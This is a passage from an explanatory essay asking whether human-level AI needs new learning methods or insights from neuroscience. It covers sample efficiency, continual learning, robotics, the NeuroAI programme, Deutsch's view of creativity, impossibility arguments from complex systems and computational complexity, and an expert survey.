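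To compare a general learning program fairly with a person, Byrnes proposes giving it the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then 30 hours of driving practice. He says no existing program would then drive as well as a person, because otherwise someone would have built self-driving cars that way. He thinks better methods exist and human-level AI could eventually be trained on a single gaming computer's graphics chip. Another writer, Yarrow Bouchard, also believes something fundamental is missing but concludes human-level AI is far away. They disagree about how soon people will find what is missing, and we cannot infer that from the size of the gap.

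One candidate for the missing method is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to practise or plan. After about two hours of play at each of 26 Atari games, one such program, EfficientZero V2, beat the human score on 15. On *Private Eye*, which rarely gives rewards, it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000. Byrnes expects the missing method to belong to this family. The essay's author thinks a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few ordinary improvements, has a 60 per cent chance of learning from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person.

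The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggests that evolution shaped what the brain learns through reward functions specified in the genome. These are the rules that decide which experiences count as good or bad. A baby that finds faces and speech rewarding will attend to them and learn about people sooner. These rules would fit into a small genome, since a rule such as "look at faces" is much shorter than everything a child learns by following it. Some support comes from AI. Agent57, a program rewarded partly for finding anything new, beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari test.

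Marblestone's idea gives neuroscientists something specific to look for, but if he is right, some of the answer may lie in the brainstem and hypothalamus, whose evolved instincts Byrnes expects to be especially hard to explain. An engineer might do better to try many rewards and keep the ones that work. Curiosity was easy enough to add to a program, but nobody knows whether the other human rewards would be.

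### Learning after training ends

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model can use any information in its current context, but if someone corrects it in one conversation, it will make the same mistake in the next unless other software has saved the correction.

Continuing to train a network on only new experience tends to damage its old skills. For example, a network that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results can learn to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 1 and 1. Suppose it is then trained to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only the first weight affects this answer, so training raises it to 3, and the network now answers 4 to the old problem. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both problems, and training on a mixture of old and new examples finds them.

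When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus often fire again in the same order as during the run, and many neuroscientists think this replay helps the animal keep what it learned. AI programs use replay too. EfficientZero V2, for example, revisits its old games and learns more from them as its predictions improve. Replay in the hippocampus is a good reason to try it in AI, but a programmer who saw a network forget old examples could also think of mixing them back in.

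Another approach is to give the model notes instead of changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when other software managed its memory, which suggests how much this can help within one game. But a job lasts longer than a game. At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, someone who works 2,000 hours a year takes in about 5 million tokens in that time. Many current models can read about a million at once, so they would need a good way to decide what to keep. Employees also gain skill over the year, which is hard to write down.

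The developer could instead retrain the model regularly on records of its work, mixed with older examples. This is ordinary engineering, though doing it separately for every customer would be expensive. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that a general solution will combine model-based learning with a way of compressing recent text into the weights, and will use much more computing for each new experience. One commenter there thinks scale could produce human-level AI without such a breakthrough, but that the resulting AI would be slow to learn deep skills.

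### Physical skill

Human-level AI, as defined here, does not include physical skill, because a machine could do nearly all intellectual work without being able to load a dishwasher. Physical skill is still relevant if intellectual ability depends on it, or if one learning method would produce both.

Robots are far behind. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended jobs with one. The arm is evidently good enough, since it works when a person controls it.

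In driving, the gap between people and machines is smaller than some comparisons suggest. Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday physical experience. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles, which at 30 miles an hour is 6.7 million hours, or only about 74 times as much, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which raises its figure. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, about 3,700 times as much, but the company may not have trained on all of them.

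The LessWrong essay attributes much of the difficulty of self-driving to the computer in the car. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion four-bit weights, or about one for every 4,700 synapses in a brain. A smaller network needs more data to reach the same error. Putting larger computers in cars would test this explanation without new neuroscience. But limited memory would not explain the trouble with robot arms, which can take instructions from a data centre if the connection is fast enough.

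LeCun often cites animals, which learn how objects behave without language. In a 2022 paper, he proposed that machines should do the same by learning a model of the world that predicts what will happen next. He leaves engineers to design the mechanism rather than taking it from animals. Dreamer 4 (2025) shows how this can work. It learned a simulation of *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, practised inside it, and then managed to collect diamonds, a long task, in the real game, which it had never played.

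### The NeuroAI programme

LeCun and Marblestone, with 25 others, co-wrote the best-known appeal for AI to learn more from the brain, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023). They call for more basic research where neuroscience and AI meet, and propose an "embodied Turing test" that compares artificial animals with real ones. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. They hope that working on abilities people share with other animals will provide a foundation for human-like intelligence.

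Their stated reason is that this research would speed up AI. This could be true even if human-level AI arrived first by another route, so it doesn't show that brain science is necessary. They call neuroscience an essential driver of AI's past progress, but most of the ideas AI has borrowed are decades old. The embodied Turing test sets a goal but doesn't show that only brain science can reach it. The test would still be useful, because it would show where present methods fail on tasks that animals find easy.

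The programme has since grown. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* reviews a November 2024 workshop held by the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative. Some speakers discussed insects, computing with the branches of single neurons, and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell. Others used AI to study the brain, including Evelina Fedorenko, who spoke about language models as models of how people process language. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a researcher who works on both fields likewise thinks that people who study the mind should learn from AI about the scale and richness of experience.

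A neuroscientist might still discover a method that makes learning a thousand times more efficient. Anyone who claims that AI has to wait for such a discovery would have to explain why engineers could not find an equivalent by experiment. Byrnes and Marblestone can both hold that the brain is the best place to look without explaining this.

### Deutsch on creativity

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that building human-level AI requires a theory, which he expects to come from philosophy rather than neuroscience. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind, must be possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. He thinks people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations, which nobody can program yet because nobody knows how it works.

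Deutsch is influenced by the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses, rather than by deriving them from observations. On this view, predicting the next observation from past ones is the wrong kind of task. A person who has seen the sun rise every day can predict tomorrow's sunrise without knowing that the Earth turns, but would predict wrongly on a spacecraft.

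He compares building AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we make them tall enough. The comparison leaves out training, which adjusts a network thousands of times according to how well it performs. Making a skyscraper taller involves no such correction toward flight. Evolution also worked by adjustment, and it produced creative people without a theory of creativity.

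Deutsch can answer that a search needs a test, and that nobody has a general test for good explanations. This is a real difficulty, because a computer can check a proof or run a program but can't so easily score a new idea in biology before anyone has done the experiments. Still, people often recognise a good explanation without being able to define one, and developers already train models on human judgements of the models' answers. Systems that solve research-level mathematics problems have found steps that nobody gave them, but they have shown much less ability to decide which problems deserve attention, which is closer to what Deutsch means by creativity.

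### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which says that AGI is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps. Shortened, it runs:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its thinking in software.
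2. The brain is a complex system.
3. No mathematics can model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour reliably.

Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

They use "complex system" to mean, among other things, a system whose behaviour depends on more than its last few states and that averages cannot describe without losing information. They say even an approximate model fails because its errors grow exponentially. This argument resembles Lee's comparison with the weather and has the same weakness, since a copied brain can drift from the original and still be capable.

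Rapaport mainly replies that AI does not need a perfect model. He thinks a machine could simulate human intelligence well enough without emulating the brain. A self-driving car would be worth having if it had fewer serious accidents than people do, yet Landgrebe and Smith ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof. People don't have a perfect model of the world either. They ignore most of it, and Rapaport thinks they could not act if they tried to take in everything.

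Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith confuse what nobody knows how to do with what nobody could ever do. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. He did this by showing that assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They argue that existing mathematics falls short and that leading physicists have ruled out the revolution that would be needed. Rapaport notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic and understandable by people.

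One of their claims has already been tested. They wrote that it was impossible "to even begin to collect the gigantic amounts of data" needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport remarks that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, although he denies that it understands what it says. Current models still sometimes give replies that don't follow from the conversation, as people do.

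Rapaport doesn't show that an imperfect model will be good enough for every human job, and he doubted in 2023 that neural networks could manage without other methods. But Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument fails if either its first or third step fails. The first step is an extreme form of the brain-first claim. They need it because a machine that worked differently from a brain would not have to model one.

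### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI built in the short run is at best a decoy.

They imagine an engineer who has a supply of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program below a certain length that behaves like a person in new situations. The program only has to do better than chance by more than a negligible amount. They generously assume that the examples contain no mistakes, that she can easily get more, and that she may use any learning method that anyone ever invents.

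They found that this problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that stays reasonably fast in every case as the problem grows. For example, if the number of steps doubles with each extra item, 100 items take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, and the El Capitan supercomputer would need more than 20,000 years to run them. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists. If they are right, no learning method can solve every case of the engineer's problem in a practical time.

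The weakness is in "every case". *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) points out that the informal argument is about human situations and behaviour, whereas the proof allows the examples to follow any pattern that a computer could generate in a reasonable time. Some of those patterns are nothing like human behaviour, such as a secret code in which the right response to each situation looks random to anyone without the key. Proving that no method can quickly learn every such pattern therefore does not show that no method can quickly learn human behaviour.

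To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard patterns. That requires a precise description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Language models' success at predicting what people write suggests that much of human behaviour is learnable, though van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a convincing decoy would have the same success.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language research, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Brain science could therefore help by narrowing down which programs a learner should consider. But engineers also narrow them down whenever they choose a network design because it learned well in earlier tests. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs* claims only that nobody has proved AGI by learning to be impossible, not that it has been shown to be possible.

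### What surveyed experts expect

Many AI researchers think that something is missing. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics, in which 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field, and people who train the largest models were probably a small minority. What counts as "current AI approaches" also changes. One commenter on the LessWrong essay notes that training on tasks with automatically checkable answers became central to every leading model during 2025, and thinks another new method could spread as quickly. A respondent who doubted that scaling would be enough might have thought a new method of this kind was what was missing.

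The survey question did not mention neuroscience. Respondents would have given the same answer whether they expected AI to need a better form of memory, wanted a theory of creativity or thought researchers must first explain the cortex. The survey is therefore good evidence that many experts expected AGI to require new ideas, but it does not show how many expected those ideas to come from studying the brain.
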